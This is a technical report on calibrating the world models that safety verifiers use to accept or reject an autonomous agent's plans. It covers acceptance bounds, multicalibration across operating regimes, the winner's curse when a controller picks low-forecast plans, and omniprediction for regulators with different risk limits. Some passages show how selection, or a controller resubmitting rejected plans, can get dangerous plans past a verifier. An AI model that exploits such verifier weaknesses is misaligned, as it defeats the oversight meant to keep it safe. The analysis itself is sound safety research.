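This acceptance bound was derived for this report from weighted calibration. The algebra is routine, and closely related results have been published, but this bound is not itself a published theorem.

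Suppose the limit is t = 0.01, the tolerance is e = 0.002 and the verifier accepts a fifth of all cases. Out of 10,000 cases, it accepts 2,000. The forecasts predict at most 20 violations among these, and calibration error can add another 20, because 0.002 of 10,000 is 20. The violation rate among accepted cases is therefore at most 40 in 2,000, or 0.02, which is twice the limit even though the tolerance is only a fifth of it.

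With the same t and e, the bound is 1.2% for a verifier that accepts every case and 11% for one that accepts 2% of cases. Tightening the limit t can therefore raise the bound. If the engineers cut t to 0.5% and the verifier then accepts only 5% of cases, the bound rises from 2% to 4.5%, unless they also find a model with a smaller error on the cases the verifier still accepts.

*LEC* (Wang, Aniri and colleagues, 2025) uses the same algebra to decide which of a language model's answers to accept. It rewrites the goal of keeping the error rate among accepted answers below a target α as a requirement that the number of accepted errors, minus α times the number of acceptances, be at most zero on average. With a finite set of test cases, it requires this difference to be at most −1. For a 2% target and 500 accepted test cases, that allows 9 errors instead of 10.

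Their method doesn't need the score to be a probability. It tries different thresholds and keeps the highest one that passes. A verifier could use the world model's risk forecast in the same way, only to rank plans, with a threshold chosen using the test data. The engineers would then have to choose a new threshold for every new target, whereas a calibrated forecast can be used with several limits.

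In practice, the share accepted is an estimate. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) therefore requires a proven lower bound on that share as well as the bound on risk. The lower bound also shows when a system is safe only because it almost never acts.

The worst case assumed in dividing by the share accepted can happen. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that replaces its current behaviour with a new one only when its world model predicts a large enough improvement. The paper gives the example of an error estimate that holds in all but a small fraction α of cases. The estimate looks excellent over all cases, but a rule that happened to select exactly the cases where it fails would be wrong every time.

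### Errors that do not affect the verdict

The acceptance condition depends on no forecast except p, so the model can be wrong about everything else. In an extreme example from Zhu and colleagues, the next state has two components, and only the first affects the reward. The second is always 0 in reality and always 1 in the model, so the model never forecasts a correct next state. Its error is as large as it can be in total variation, a standard distance between probability distributions, but it still gives the exact value of every policy.

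They also construct the opposite case, in which two actions have almost the same chance of success. The second is slightly worse than the first in reality but slightly better in the model. An agent that relies on the model then picks the wrong action, however small the model's error. A low overall prediction error is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for a good decision. The decision depends on how large the error is relative to the difference between the actions' real chances of success.

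*Safe Probability* (2016) gives a general definition of what it means for a distribution to be calibrated for one stated quantity, given another. Under this definition, the same distribution can be safe to use for some predictions and not for others.

The condition also doesn't cover rejected plans, so a model can satisfy it even if it makes the car brake unnecessarily. Engineers who want a useful car therefore have to measure a second quantity, such as the share of harmless plans that the verifier rejects. Improving it takes accuracy as well as calibration.

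### Risk that differs between operating regimes

Errors can also cancel within the accepted set. Suppose half of the 2,000 accepted cases are day driving and half are night driving, and the model predicts a 1% risk for all of them. Twenty cars leave the track, all at night. The average risk across the accepted cases is 1%, as predicted, so the model passes with e = 0. But the risk is 2% at night, twice the limit, and zero by day.

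Whether this matters depends on what the engineers use the number for. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, describes calibration on a set of events as a forecast of how many will occur, with no information about which ones. Such a forecast is enough when every event in the set matters equally. If a departure does equal harm by day and by night, the forecast of 20 departures gives the correct total harm. If a departure at night does three times as much harm because rescue takes longer, the model's forecast of 10 departures by day and 10 by night gives 10 × 1 + 10 × 3 = 40 units of harm. The real total is 60, because all 20 departures happen at night. Höltgen proves that the total is correct if the predictions are calibrated separately on each set of events with equal value.

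A customer who drives only at night faces a 2% risk from a system with a 1% limit, and the average risk across all customers rises in winter, when there is more darkness. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) describes a similar case, in which the spread of a model's predictions is too wide in daytime and too narrow at dusk and dawn. Its proposed certification test checks calibration over all the data and then within groups that are meaningful to people, such as time of day.

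Multicalibration over operating regimes builds this into the guarantee. For each regime G on a list, the engineers require

E[ 1[A] · 1[G] · (Z − p) ] ≤ e,

where 1[G] is 1 for cases in the regime. The same derivation as before gives a violation rate of at most t + e / P(A and G) among the accepted cases in G. In the example, the night-time error is 10 extra departures in 10,000 cases, so a test with a tolerance below 0.001 would find it.

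The denominator is now P(A and G), which is smaller. If night driving made up a tenth of accepted cases, P(A and G) would be 0.02, and a tolerance of 0.002 would only guarantee a night-time risk below 11%. To get back to 2%, the engineers would need a tolerance of 0.0002.

Noarov and colleagues work out what a list of such requirements costs. Their algorithm makes a sequence of predictions that are unbiased on every event in a list, where an event can depend on both the circumstances and the prediction itself. "The verifier accepts, and it is night" is an event of this kind. After T predictions, the average error within an event that has occurred N times is at most of the order of

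ln(d · M · T) / √N,

where M is the number of events on the list and d is the number of quantities predicted, here one. The number of regimes appears only inside the logarithm. With a million predictions, going from 10 events to 1,000 raises the bound by less than a third. The number of cases in each regime matters far more: a regime with a hundredth as many cases has a bound ten times as large. A long list is therefore affordable if every regime on it is common, but rare regimes need a lot of driving, especially when violations are rare too.

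Computing time also grows with the length of the list, though only polynomially. Including every combination of 30 yes-or-no conditions would make a list of over a billion regimes, most of them empty.

For each regime, the list has to include the plans that the verifier accepts. Zhu and colleagues calibrate their error estimates separately within each group, but warn that this doesn't cover the cases the agent later selects within a group. Similarly, a model can be right on average about night driving and still be overconfident about the night-time plans the verifier accepts.

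### Choosing the plan with the lowest forecast

The discussion so far has taken the cases as given. A real controller usually generates several plans and proposes one that looks good, which favours plans whose risk the model underestimates.

Suppose two plans each have a true risk of 0.05. For each plan independently, the model predicts a risk of 0 or 0.10 with equal probability, so its predictions are right on average. The controller picks the plan with the lower predicted risk. The lower prediction is 0.10 only when both are, which happens a quarter of the time, so it averages 0.025. The chosen plan's true risk is still 0.05, twice its average predicted risk. With ten such plans, the average predicted risk of the chosen plan falls to about 0.0001, while its true risk remains 0.05.

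This model would fail the acceptance test even on plans picked at random, because plans with a forecast of 0 go wrong 5% of the time. A model with a less obvious fault can pass. For example, a bend might be icy half the time. On ice, both of the controller's plans have a 10% risk of leaving the track, and on a dry road neither has any. The model uses a different part of the image for each plan to detect whether there is ice, and each result is correct with probability 80%, independently of the other. It forecasts a risk of 8% if it detects ice and 2% if it doesn't. Both forecasts match the actual risk for a plan picked at random, so the forecast chance of leaving the track is fully calibrated.

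Now let the verifier accept forecasts of up to 2%, and let the controller always propose the plan with the lower forecast. In 10,000 visits to the bend:

| What the model detects | Visits | Forecast for the chosen plan | Departures forecast | Departures in reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ice for either plan | 3,400 | 2% | 68 | 20 |
| Ice for one plan only | 3,200 | 2% | 64 | 160 |
| Ice for both plans | 3,400 | 8% | none (rejected) | none (rejected) |

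The verifier accepts 6,600 plans. The model forecasts that the car will leave the track in 132 of them, but it does so in 180, so the risk among accepted plans is 2.7% rather than the forecast 2%. When the model detects ice for only one of two plans, its forecast for that plan is evidence that the road may be icy, but the controller discards the forecast along with the plan.

The test therefore has to use the forecast and the outcome of the plan that the controller chose. It finds no error when run on plans picked at random. On the chosen plans, it finds 48 more departures than forecast in 10,000 visits, so e is 0.0048. With two thirds of visits accepted, the acceptance bound gives 2.7%, which is correct.

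A test on chosen plans is valid only for the procedure that chose them. Zhu and colleagues treat the selection procedure as part of the population on which they calibrate, so any change to it, such as a controller comparing ten plans instead of two, requires new calibration. *CASEL* (2026), which decides when an agent may act without further checks, gives a similar warning about its risk bound. The bound covers the accepted actions as a whole, and selecting further among them can yield a higher proportion of bad ones.

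Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, gives the example of a warehouse delivery robot that trains mostly in the main corridor and then finds a rarely used shortcut that appears to offer a high reward. The world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but its training data don't include the forklifts that use it. An optimiser tends to select places like this, where the predicted outcome is good but there is little data to support the prediction.

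Decision researchers call the general effect the winner's curse, and it is easy to underestimate. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) found 55 papers from the past decade of *Management Science* that report gains from a data-driven policy, and 53 of them estimated the gains with a predictive model. The usual defences of such estimates are that the model is accurate, stable and well calibrated, that the historical data come from random assignment, that the type of model is flexible enough to contain the truth, and that a second model, trained on separate data, evaluates the policy. Bastani and colleagues show that the gains can be spurious even when all of these conditions hold.

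They also simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities to improve employment, in which no policy could do better than random assignment. The standard method reported gains of about 60%. Models of this kind shrink their estimates where data are scarce, and the resulting bias is small on the historical data but can become large on the assignments that an optimiser selects. A second model trained the same way can share the bias, even if the two models share no training data. A verifier therefore has reason to compare forecasts with real outcomes, for which a second world model is a poor substitute.

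An engineer who can't fix the selection procedure in advance can instead bound the model's error everywhere. Zhu and colleagues sample each combination of state and action many times and obtain an error bound that holds for all of them at once. The bound stays valid however the agent later picks its plans, and even if the agent fits new models to the same samples. For a toy world with 100 states and 5 actions, their formula requires about 400,000 samples of each combination, or 200 million in total, to estimate the transition probabilities to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. The bound doesn't apply to continuous states or camera images. Protecting against every possible selection therefore still requires most of the work that calibrating only the specification event was meant to avoid.

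Testing on chosen plans takes much less work but assumes the controller doesn't change. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robot policies, points out that training a policy against a verifier breaks this assumption, because the new policy's behaviour no longer comes from the same distribution as the calibration data.

### Errors per step and errors per trajectory

The per-step bound of Dalrymple and colleagues, (1 − ε)ⁿ, falls quickly as trajectories get longer. At ten steps a second, 100 seconds of driving takes n = 1,000 steps. If the model's error rate is ε = 0.001 per step, the bound guarantees a probability of only about 0.37 that the car meets the specification for that long. For a guarantee of 99%, ε would have to be about one in 100,000.

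The real car may do far better than 37%, because the bound also counts harmless errors. Calibrating the whole-trajectory event directly avoids this. The model gives one probability that the car will leave the track at some point in the 100 seconds, and the engineers compare it with what happened. Mao and colleagues calibrate a probability of this kind. The acceptance bound doesn't depend on the number of steps, so with t = 0.01, e = 0.002 and P(A) = 0.2, the violation rate is at most 2% whether the trajectory has ten steps or a thousand.

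An identity that Zhu and colleagues prove explains the difference. Adapted to risk, it says that

true risk − predicted risk = Σ (R − M), summed over the steps of the trajectory.

Here R is the predicted risk for the rest of the trajectory, averaged over the next states that really occur, and M is the same predicted risk averaged over the next states the model forecasts. Both are also averaged over the states the car really visits. If the model misplaces a shadow, the remaining risk is unchanged, so the step contributes nothing. If it overestimates the grip, the car ends up further out than forecast, where the remaining risk is higher, so the step contributes a positive amount. Contributions of opposite sign cancel.

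Suppose the model is wrong at one step in a thousand, and each error raises the risk of leaving the track by one percentage point. Over 1,000 steps, the true risk is then about one percentage point higher than predicted, but the per-step bound has to allow for a difference of 63 percentage points.

A drawback of direct calibration is that it gets fewer checks from the same data. A recording of 1,000 steps provides 1,000 checks of a per-step model but only one check of the whole-trajectory forecast. *CASEL* takes only one record from each trajectory because steps in the same trajectory depend on each other, so counting them separately would overstate the evidence. When violations are rare, testing with one check per trajectory can take a long time.

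A good per-step model is also reusable. If the specification changes from "stay on the track" to "stay on the track and below 50 km/h", the per-step bound still applies, and the verifier only needs to recompute the risk. The bound also holds for any controller, provided that the error rate is below ε in the states that controller reaches. The directly calibrated probability applies only to the event and controller it was calibrated for.

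Checking a whole trajectory requires a rule that labels it as a success or a violation. *No Free Checker* reports that, in the work it covers, the most common way to score whole trajectories is to write the specification in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time. A program then computes how far a trajectory is from violating the specification. The same program works on recorded runs, simulated runs and futures predicted by a trained model, so forecasts and outcomes can be scored in the same way.

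### Average guarantees and proofs about every case

The acceptance bound is the sum of two terms. The first is t, and the verifier can prove for each plan separately that its risk in the world model is at most t. The second, e / P(A), is measured by comparing forecasts with outcomes over many cases. The bound therefore holds only on average, even though the first term can be proved for each plan.

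A 2% violation rate among 2,000 accepted plans could mean that 1,960 were certain to succeed and 40 were certain to fail. Anyone who learned to recreate the conditions of those 40 plans could make the car fail every time.

A proof that covers every case rules this out, as long as its assumptions hold. For example, a calculation can show that a car always stops before the edge if the track is dry, the brakes deliver at least a stated force and the speed is below a stated limit. Somebody still has to find out how often those conditions hold.

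In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) separate these two kinds of uncertainty. One of their test systems is a simulated car that must gain momentum to climb a hill and estimates its position from images. They first collect data on the vision system's errors and build a model with a range for each transition probability instead of a single value, so the model represents a set of possible systems. A model checker, a program that computes such probabilities exhaustively, then finds an upper limit β on the chance that any system in the set violates the specification.

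In the final step, Peper and colleagues use fresh data from a new environment, such as one with different lighting, to compute the probability, at least 1 − γ, that the new system lies within the set. This gives a nested guarantee that, with confidence 1 − γ, the system meets the specification with probability at least 1 − β. If β is 5% and γ is 10%, an engineer can be 90% confident that the model covers the new environment, and if it does, at most 5% of runs fail.

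This guarantee is stronger than the acceptance bound in one respect, because it covers the worst system in the set and visibly weakens when the environment changes. The acceptance bound describes one system in one distribution of situations and does not reflect later changes to either. But the nested guarantee requires an interval model of the vision errors in every part of the state space, and Peper and colleagues also assume that the controller and the car's dynamics are known exactly. Calibrating the specification event requires neither that model nor exact knowledge of the controller and dynamics. The nested guarantee also still allows a fraction β of runs to fail.

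### Published work closest to the proposal

Searches of research papers and the wider web up to December 2026 found no work that directly proposes calibrating the world model of a guaranteed-safe AI system only to the events its specification checks. The idea may well exist in a forum post or a grant application. All of its parts have been published, but in separate literatures.

Zhu and colleagues come closest, with an agent that follows its world model only when the predicted advantage of a new behaviour over the current one exceeds a certified bound on the model errors that affect this comparison. Otherwise the agent checks the model. The certificate concerns only the difference in value between two behaviours, so an agent could pass the test by improving on a dangerous baseline and still exceed the absolute limit that a safety specification sets on the probability of violation.

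The rule for when to trust the world model was also tested on language models that call software tools. On one benchmark, BFCL v4, the small model Llama-3.1-8B completed 69% of tasks on its own, 22.5% when it always followed the world model, and 78% when it used the rule. On the two other benchmarks, always following the world model did slightly better than ignoring it, and the rule did much better than either. These tests measured task success, not safety limits, but they suggest that a world model can improve results when followed selectively even if always following it makes them worse.

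Delgrange's proposal is closer in its aims. It treats verification as continuing calibration between a learned world model and the real environment, in which the verifier rejects updates or requests more data when the safety margin becomes too small. But it calibrates the error of the model's simplified picture of the world, including its transition probabilities and rewards. Delgrange doesn't suggest restricting calibration to the events in the specification.

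The thesis behind ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme describes a "gatekeeper", an AI that keeps an autonomous agent within agreed specifications. Its job is to "fully understand the real-world interactions and consequences" of the agent. The acceptance bound requires much less than full understanding, but it holds only for the controller, plans and conditions that the engineers tested.

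## Proofs that one predictor can serve many loss functions

Regulators who use the same world model may set different limits on the chance of leaving the track. One might choose 5%, another 15%, and a third might choose a limit years after engineers have trained the model. If one set of forecasts could serve all of them well, the engineers would not have to retrain the model for each new limit.

Full calibration gives every customer an accurate estimate of the average loss, but it doesn't ensure that the forecasts make good use of the camera. Take the fully calibrated model from the 1,000 test-track plans again, and suppose that every departure happened on a wet track:

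| Track | Forecast chance of leaving | Plans | Departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 2% | 400 | 0 |
| Wet | 2% | 100 | 10 |
| Dry | 10% | 200 | 0 |
| Wet | 10% | 100 | 30 |
| Wet | 40% | 200 | 80 |

With the 5% limit, the best response to the forecasts has a loss of 580, as before. A rule that ignores the model and allows a plan only if the track is dry has no departures and 280 needless rejections, so its loss is 280. Decision calibration can't reveal that this rule does better, because it compares the best response only with other rules that use the forecast, and the forecast doesn't show whether the track is wet.

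### Omnipredictors and the remapping

Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, proposed a guarantee that covers rules of this kind. Let L be a class of losses and C a class of comparison rules, each of which chooses an action c(x) after seeing the whole input x. As before, r(x) is the forecast chance of leaving the track, and B is 1 if the car leaves and 0 if it stays. The predictor r is an omnipredictor for L and C, with error ε, if

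E[ ℓ(B, best_ℓ(r(X))) ] ≤ E[ ℓ(B, c(X)) ] + ε

for every loss ℓ in L and every rule c in C. The engineers train r once, without knowing the loss. The rule on the right may be the one in C that suits this particular loss best.

The best response to ℓ, written best_ℓ, maps the forecast to an action by a fixed formula that requires no further data. With squared loss, (y − a)², the best number to report is the probability itself, so the remapping changes nothing. With absolute loss, |y − a|, the best report is 1 if the probability is above one half and 0 if it is below. For a plan with a 30% risk, the best report is therefore 0.3 under squared loss and 0 under absolute loss, so no single output is right for both without remapping. The remapping can turn 0.3 into 0 but can't recover 0.3 from 0, so a model trained only to minimise absolute loss discards information needed to minimise squared loss.

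The true probability of the event given the input is an omnipredictor with zero error for every L and C, but in general nobody can learn it from data. Comparing the predictor only with the hypotheses in C makes the goal attainable.

Training one simple rule and adjusting it for other losses doesn't work in general, as an example adapted from *Omnipredictors* shows. Suppose u measures the car's speed and g its grip, both between 0.1 and 1, and the true risk is u/(u + g). The ideal rule rejects a plan when u is greater than g for a 50% limit, and when 3u is greater than g for a 25% limit. Recalibrating the first rule's score, u − g, can't produce the second rule, because a plan with u = 0.1 and g = 0.4 has the same score as one with u = 0.6 and g = 0.9, but their risks are 20% and 40%, on opposite sides of the 25% limit.

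### Multicalibration and convex losses

Gopalan and colleagues' main theorem in that paper is that a predictor multicalibrated for C is an omnipredictor for C and for all convex losses that don't change too steeply with the action. A loss is convex if the loss of an action halfway between two others is never more than the average of their losses. The verifier's loss qualifies when the action a is the probability of rejecting the plan, because it is then 19(1 − a) if the car would leave the track and a if it would stay, and both are straight lines.

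The proof treats each forecast value separately. For example, 30 of the 300 plans forecast at 10% leave the track, and the rule allows only dry-track plans.

1. Replace the rule's actions by two averages, one over the plans that leave the track and one over those that stay. Because the loss is convex, this can't increase it. In the example, the rule rejects 100% of the plans that leave and 26% of those that stay (70 out of 270).
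2. If the predictor is multicalibrated, the two averages are nearly equal, so the rule does no better than a single constant action for all plans with this forecast. In the example they are far apart, so the model isn't multicalibrated for this rule, which can distinguish dangerous plans from harmless ones with the same forecast.
3. No constant action has a lower expected loss than the best response to the true frequency, and the forecast matches that frequency.

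Suppose we compute the absolute covariance between a rule's action and the outcome at each forecast value, and the average over the forecast values is at most α. Then the omnipredictor's error is at most 2α times the maximum rate at which the loss changes with the action. For the verifier with the 5% limit, that rate is 19, so the error is at most 38α per plan.

The theorem also covers weighted sums of the functions in C, with a larger error, but not rules that apply a threshold to one of these functions. Suppose C contains only the car's speed. Among the plans forecast at 20%, a third are at low speed with a 10% risk, a third at medium speed with a 40% risk, and a third at high speed with a 10% risk. Speed and departures are uncorrelated, so the forecast passes. A verifier with a 15% limit rejects all these plans, although it would do better to allow the slow ones. Engineers who want their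 model to match a rule such as "reject above 50 km/h" have to add the rule itself to C. The theorem can also fail when the loss isn't convex.

### A proof with simulated outcomes

Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, gave a more direct proof that doesn't need convexity. It compares the real world with a simulated one in which the forecasts are true. The inputs are the same, but a simulated outcome B̂ replaces B and equals 1 with probability r(x). A predictor has outcome indistinguishability for a set of tests if none of them gives noticeably different average results on real and simulated outcomes. Omniprediction requires two kinds of test, both built from losses:

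- Hypothesis indistinguishability: for every loss ℓ in L and every rule c in C, E[ ℓ(B, c(X)) ] and E[ ℓ(B̂, c(X)) ] differ by at most e.
- Decision indistinguishability: for every loss ℓ in L, E[ ℓ(B, best_ℓ(r(X))) ] and E[ ℓ(B̂, best_ℓ(r(X))) ] differ by at most e.

The proof then takes one line:

true loss of best_ℓ ≤ simulated loss of best_ℓ + e ≤ simulated loss of c + e ≤ true loss of c + 2e.

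The first inequality moves from real outcomes to simulated ones, using decision indistinguishability. The second needs no assumption about the real world, because r is the true probability in the simulation, so no rule, however much of the input it uses, can have a lower average loss than the best response. The third returns to real outcomes, using hypothesis indistinguishability. The first and third inequalities each add e to the error, so the predictor is an omnipredictor with an error of 2e.

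The wet-track example fails at the last step. The best response has a loss of 580 in both worlds because the model is calibrated. In the simulation, the dry-track rule allows 28 departures (2% of 400 plans plus 10% of 200) and makes 308 needless rejections, for a loss of 840. That is worse than 580, as the second step requires, but the rule's real loss is only 280.

To check the two conditions on data, engineers can write them as averages of prediction errors. Let Δℓ(a) = ℓ(1, a) − ℓ(0, a), the extra loss from action a if the event happens. For any way of choosing actions,

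true loss − simulated loss = E[ Δℓ(action) · (B − r(X)) ].

Hypothesis indistinguishability is therefore multiaccuracy with the set of functions h(x) = Δℓ(c(x)) in place of groups:

| E[ h(X) · (B − r(X)) ] | ≤ e for every h in the set.

Decision indistinguishability is weighted calibration with weights Δℓ(best_ℓ(r)), so its tests depend only on the forecast. The tests in the first condition depend only on the input, whereas multicalibration requires checking each group at each forecast value.

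For the verifier, Δℓ is 19 when it allows a plan and −1 when it rejects one. The dry track had 28 fewer departures than forecast, and the wet track had 28 more. The true loss of the dry-track rule minus its simulated loss is therefore 19 × (−28) + (−1) × 28 = −560, which equals the true loss of 280 minus the simulated loss of 840.

A different limit would change the numbers 19 and −1 but not the sets of plans over which the errors are summed, so one test on the wet track and one on the dry track are enough to assess this rule for every limit. Gopalan and colleagues show more generally that if C consists of yes-or-no rules, multiaccuracy for C together with calibration gives omniprediction for every bounded loss, convex or not. Rules with graded outputs need more tests, because the predictor may have to be right on average at each level of the output.

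The two conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The same paper constructs a perfectly multicalibrated predictor, which is therefore an omnipredictor for convex losses. Yet its excess loss over a comparison rule is very different in the real and simulated worlds. A predictor that fails these tests can still lead to good decisions, although its estimates of the losses may be wrong.

### Proper calibration and threshold tests

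Full calibration implies decision indistinguishability for every bounded loss, but the proof also works with a weaker condition that takes less data to achieve. Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025) found in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* that it is enough to test thresholds.

Their argument starts with proper losses, for which reporting the true probability minimises the expected loss. Absolute loss is not proper, because the best report at a 30% risk is 0. But if a remapping does the rounding, a forecaster who reports 30% gets the best available result, so the loss and its remapping together form a proper loss. The same is true of any loss combined with its best response. Decision indistinguishability for all bounded losses is therefore equivalent to

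| E[ Δℓ(r(X)) · (B − r(X)) ] | ≤ e for every bounded proper loss ℓ,

which Okoroafor and colleagues call proper calibration.

There are infinitely many proper losses, but they all have the same building blocks. Each is a weighted mixture of V-shaped losses, one for each threshold v between 0 and 1. The V-shaped loss for v leads to the same decisions as the loss of a verifier that allows plans below the limit v and rejects the rest. To get it from the verifier's loss, one rescales that loss and subtracts an amount that depends only on the outcome, not on the action. The V-shaped loss has a Δℓ of +1 for forecasts below v and −1 for forecasts above it. If the losses lie between −1 and 1 and

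| E[ sign(v − r(X)) · (B − r(X)) ] | ≤ e for every v,

then the proper calibration error is at most 2e.

A verifier with three options shows how the mixture works. Allowing a plan has a loss of 19 if the car leaves the track. Allowing it with a rescue crew on standby has a loss of 0.3 for the crew and another 9 if the car leaves. Rejecting it has a loss of 1 if the car would have stayed on. The best response is to allow plans below 3%, call the crew between 3% and 7%, and reject plans above 7%. The weights Δℓ for these actions are 19, 9 and −1, which equal

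9 + 5 · sign(3% − r) + 5 · sign(7% − r).

The error in this verifier's predicted loss is therefore 9 times the overall error, plus 5 times the result of each of the two threshold tests. The overall error is also a threshold test, with v above every forecast. The weights of a best response never increase as the forecast risk rises, because a higher risk favours actions with a smaller loss if the event happens. Any decreasing step function is a sum of single steps, and a smooth decreasing function is the limit of such sums.

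Threshold tests are closely related to the cutoff calibration error of Rossellini and colleagues, which is measured over all intervals of forecasts. An interval is the difference between two thresholds, so the largest interval error is at most the largest threshold error and at least half of it.

Full calibration is stronger because errors at different forecasts can't cancel. Suppose 1,000 plans have forecasts of 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%, with 100 plans at each. The true frequencies are 10%, 10%, 30%, 30%, 50%, 50%, 70%, 70%, 90% and 90%. Every forecast is wrong by 5 percentage points, so the expected calibration error is 0.05. But the errors alternate in sign, so on each side of any threshold they cancel except for at most one group of 100 plans, which leaves an error of 5 departures. The largest threshold error, adding both sides, is 10 departures in 1,000 plans, or 0.01. Okoroafor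 and colleagues use a longer alternating sequence to show that the gap can be arbitrarily large.

In this example, a verifier with a 12% limit rejects the plans forecast at 15%, although only 10% of them leave the track. It could reduce its loss by remapping that forecast, and proper calibration does not prevent this. The calibration decision loss is the most that any decision maker with a proper loss could gain by remapping forecasts. Okoroafor and colleagues prove that a small value of either measure does not guarantee a small value of the other. If a model has 100 equally common forecasts and each is one percentage point too low, remapping helps a verifier only with the forecast nearest its limit, so the calibration decision loss is tiny. The threshold tests add up all the errors, so they measure the full percentage point. A safety engineer has reason to prefer the threshold tests here,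 because accepted plans are one percentage point riskier than forecast whatever the limit.

### What each guarantee promises

| Guarantee | Predicted loss is accurate for | Best response does nearly as well as |
|---|---|---|
| Decision calibration | each loss in L under every best response in the class | the best responses to other losses in L |
| Decision indistinguishability | each loss in L under its own best response | no other rule in general |
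| Omniprediction | no loss in general | every rule in C, including rules that use the whole input |

Decision calibration compares a predictor only with remappings of its own forecasts, whereas omniprediction also compares it with rules that see the inputs. But omniprediction guarantees good decisions without requiring accurate forecasts. A model that forecasts 0% on a dry track and 100% on a wet one has a loss of 280 with the 5% limit, as good as the dry-track rule, even though the true risk on a wet track is 30%. If the true risk on the dry track were 4%, the model would still make sensible decisions at this limit, but its forecast for the accepted plans would be 4 percentage points too low. A verifier that has to certify a level of risk should therefore require the two indistinguishability conditions, which give accurate loss estimates as well as omniprediction.

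A larger class L makes it harder for a predictor with wrong probabilities to pass. For example, suppose a departure and a needless rejection have equal losses, so the limit is 50%. The model with forecasts of 0% and 100% still rejects every wet-track plan and has a loss of 280, while allowing every plan would have a loss of 120.

Decision indistinguishability, which Okoroafor and colleagues trace to Zhao and colleagues, is weaker than decision calibration because it pairs each loss only with its own best response, not with those of other losses. With two actions and every possible limit in L, the two conditions differ by at most a constant factor, since both reduce to threshold tests. The difference grows with more actions. In the example with ten forecasts, a decision maker with ten actions could take a different one at each forecast. Decision calibration for all losses with ten actions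 pairs those choices with a loss whose Δℓ alternates between +1 and −1 across the actions, so the errors add up to 0.05 instead of cancelling. No loss produces this pattern with its own best response, because Δℓ then never increases as the forecast rises.

### Several verifiers with different limits

*Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) describes the general situation: many users receive one probability of an event, and each acts as if it were accurate. Suppose three regulators with limits of 5%, 15% and 50% share one forecast of the chance of leaving the track. The comparison class contains three rules: allow everything, reject everything, and allow only dry-track plans. A very simple model that forecasts 0% on a dry track and 30% on a wet one is calibrated on both surfaces. With the loss for a needless rejection fixed at 1, the totals over the 1,000 plans are:

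| Limit | Original model | Model with forecasts of 0% and 30% | Best rule in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 580 | 280 | 280 |
| 15% | 347 | 280 | 280 |
| 50% | 120 | 120 | 120 |

The simple model is an omnipredictor for all three regulators because it matches the best rule in the class for each one, even though that rule changes from "dry track only" to "allow everything". With the 15% limit, a model that could also recognise the 100 wet-track plans with a 10% risk would do better, reducing the loss to 247. Omniprediction guarantees only what the rules in C can achieve, so its value to a regulator depends on how good those rules are.

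The threshold tests also give each regulator an acceptance bound. The weight that selects plans below a limit t is the average of the threshold weight for t and the constant weight 1, so if every threshold error is at most e, the acceptance condition holds with tolerance e at every limit. With e = 0.002, a verifier that has a 15% limit and accepts 80% of plans gets a bound t + e / P(A) of 15.25%. For the earlier verifier with a 1% limit, the bound was 2%, twice the limit. The engineers should set the tolerance for the strictest regulator, who usually accepts the fewest plans.

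Regulators who work in different conditions, such as night driving, may each want the guarantee to hold within their own. *Panprediction* (2025) extends omniprediction to many groups and many losses at once. *Omnipredictors* had already used multicalibration to derive a version for groups, but the error in that version grows as a group becomes rarer.

Some omnipredictors choose their forecasts partly at random, which makes them a poor fit for a verifier. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) gives an example that adapts easily to the car. Suppose half the plans are for a dry track, where the car never leaves the track, and half are for a wet track, where it always does. For a dry-track plan, the model forecasts a 1/3 chance of leaving with probability 2/3, and otherwise forecasts 2/3. For a wet-track plan, the probabilities are reversed. The car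 leaves the track in a third of the plans forecast at 1/3 and two thirds of those forecast at 2/3, so the model is perfectly calibrated. But if the verifier accepts any plan forecast below 50%, a controller that keeps resubmitting a rejected wet-track plan will get it accepted after three attempts on average, and the car will then certainly leave the track.

Fixing the random choices in advance can leave a predictor miscalibrated. For example, a model that always gives the same forecast for each surface, and may use only the values 1/3 and 2/3, has a calibration error of at least 1/6. Noarov and Roth nevertheless prove that some deterministic omnipredictors need essentially no more data than random ones. They first use the data to narrow the range of forecasts allowed for each situation, with the narrowest ranges for situations that appear often, and then fix the choices.

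*Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (2026) proves that when forecasts are made one after another and an adversary may choose the situations, no forecaster can serve all bounded proper losses, because such losses can jump at any threshold. In the hard case, each outcome is a coin flip, and the result determines which half of a shrinking interval the next situation lies in. No forecaster can predict the flips, but in hindsight some threshold rule always classifies every case correctly. Regulators can avoid this problem by agreeing on a finite list of possible limits, such as whole percentages. For a finite list of losses and a finite list of comparison rules, Okoroafor and colleagues give a method whose average excess loss tends to zero even against an adversary.

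### Several events

A single number is enough for all of these regulators because they ask about the same yes-or-no event, and its probability fully describes the distribution of its outcome. That number isn't enough for a regulator who asks about a different event. Two plans can both have a 4% chance of leaving the track, while one has a 1% chance of exceeding 50 km/h and the other a 30% chance. Any remapping of the first probability gives both plans the same value, so a specification that limits both risks needs two forecasts.

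A verifier may need a separate forecast for a combined event, with its own threshold tests. If the chance of leaving the track and the chance of speeding are both 4%, the chance that at least one happens is anywhere from 4% to 8%, depending on how often they happen together. A verifier with a 5% limit on the combined event can't determine from the two individual forecasts whether that limit is met.

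In *Omnipredictors for regression and the approximate rank of convex functions* (2024), Gopalan, Okoroafor and colleagues study how much a forecast of a numerical outcome has to include. In their example, a retailer must decide how much of an item to stock before knowing the demand, and the wholesale price changes daily. At a high price the retailer should stock only what is almost sure to sell, and at a low price much more, so a forecast of average demand is not enough. They call a set of quantities sufficient statistics for a class of losses if the quantities are enough to choose a nearly optimal action for every loss in the class.

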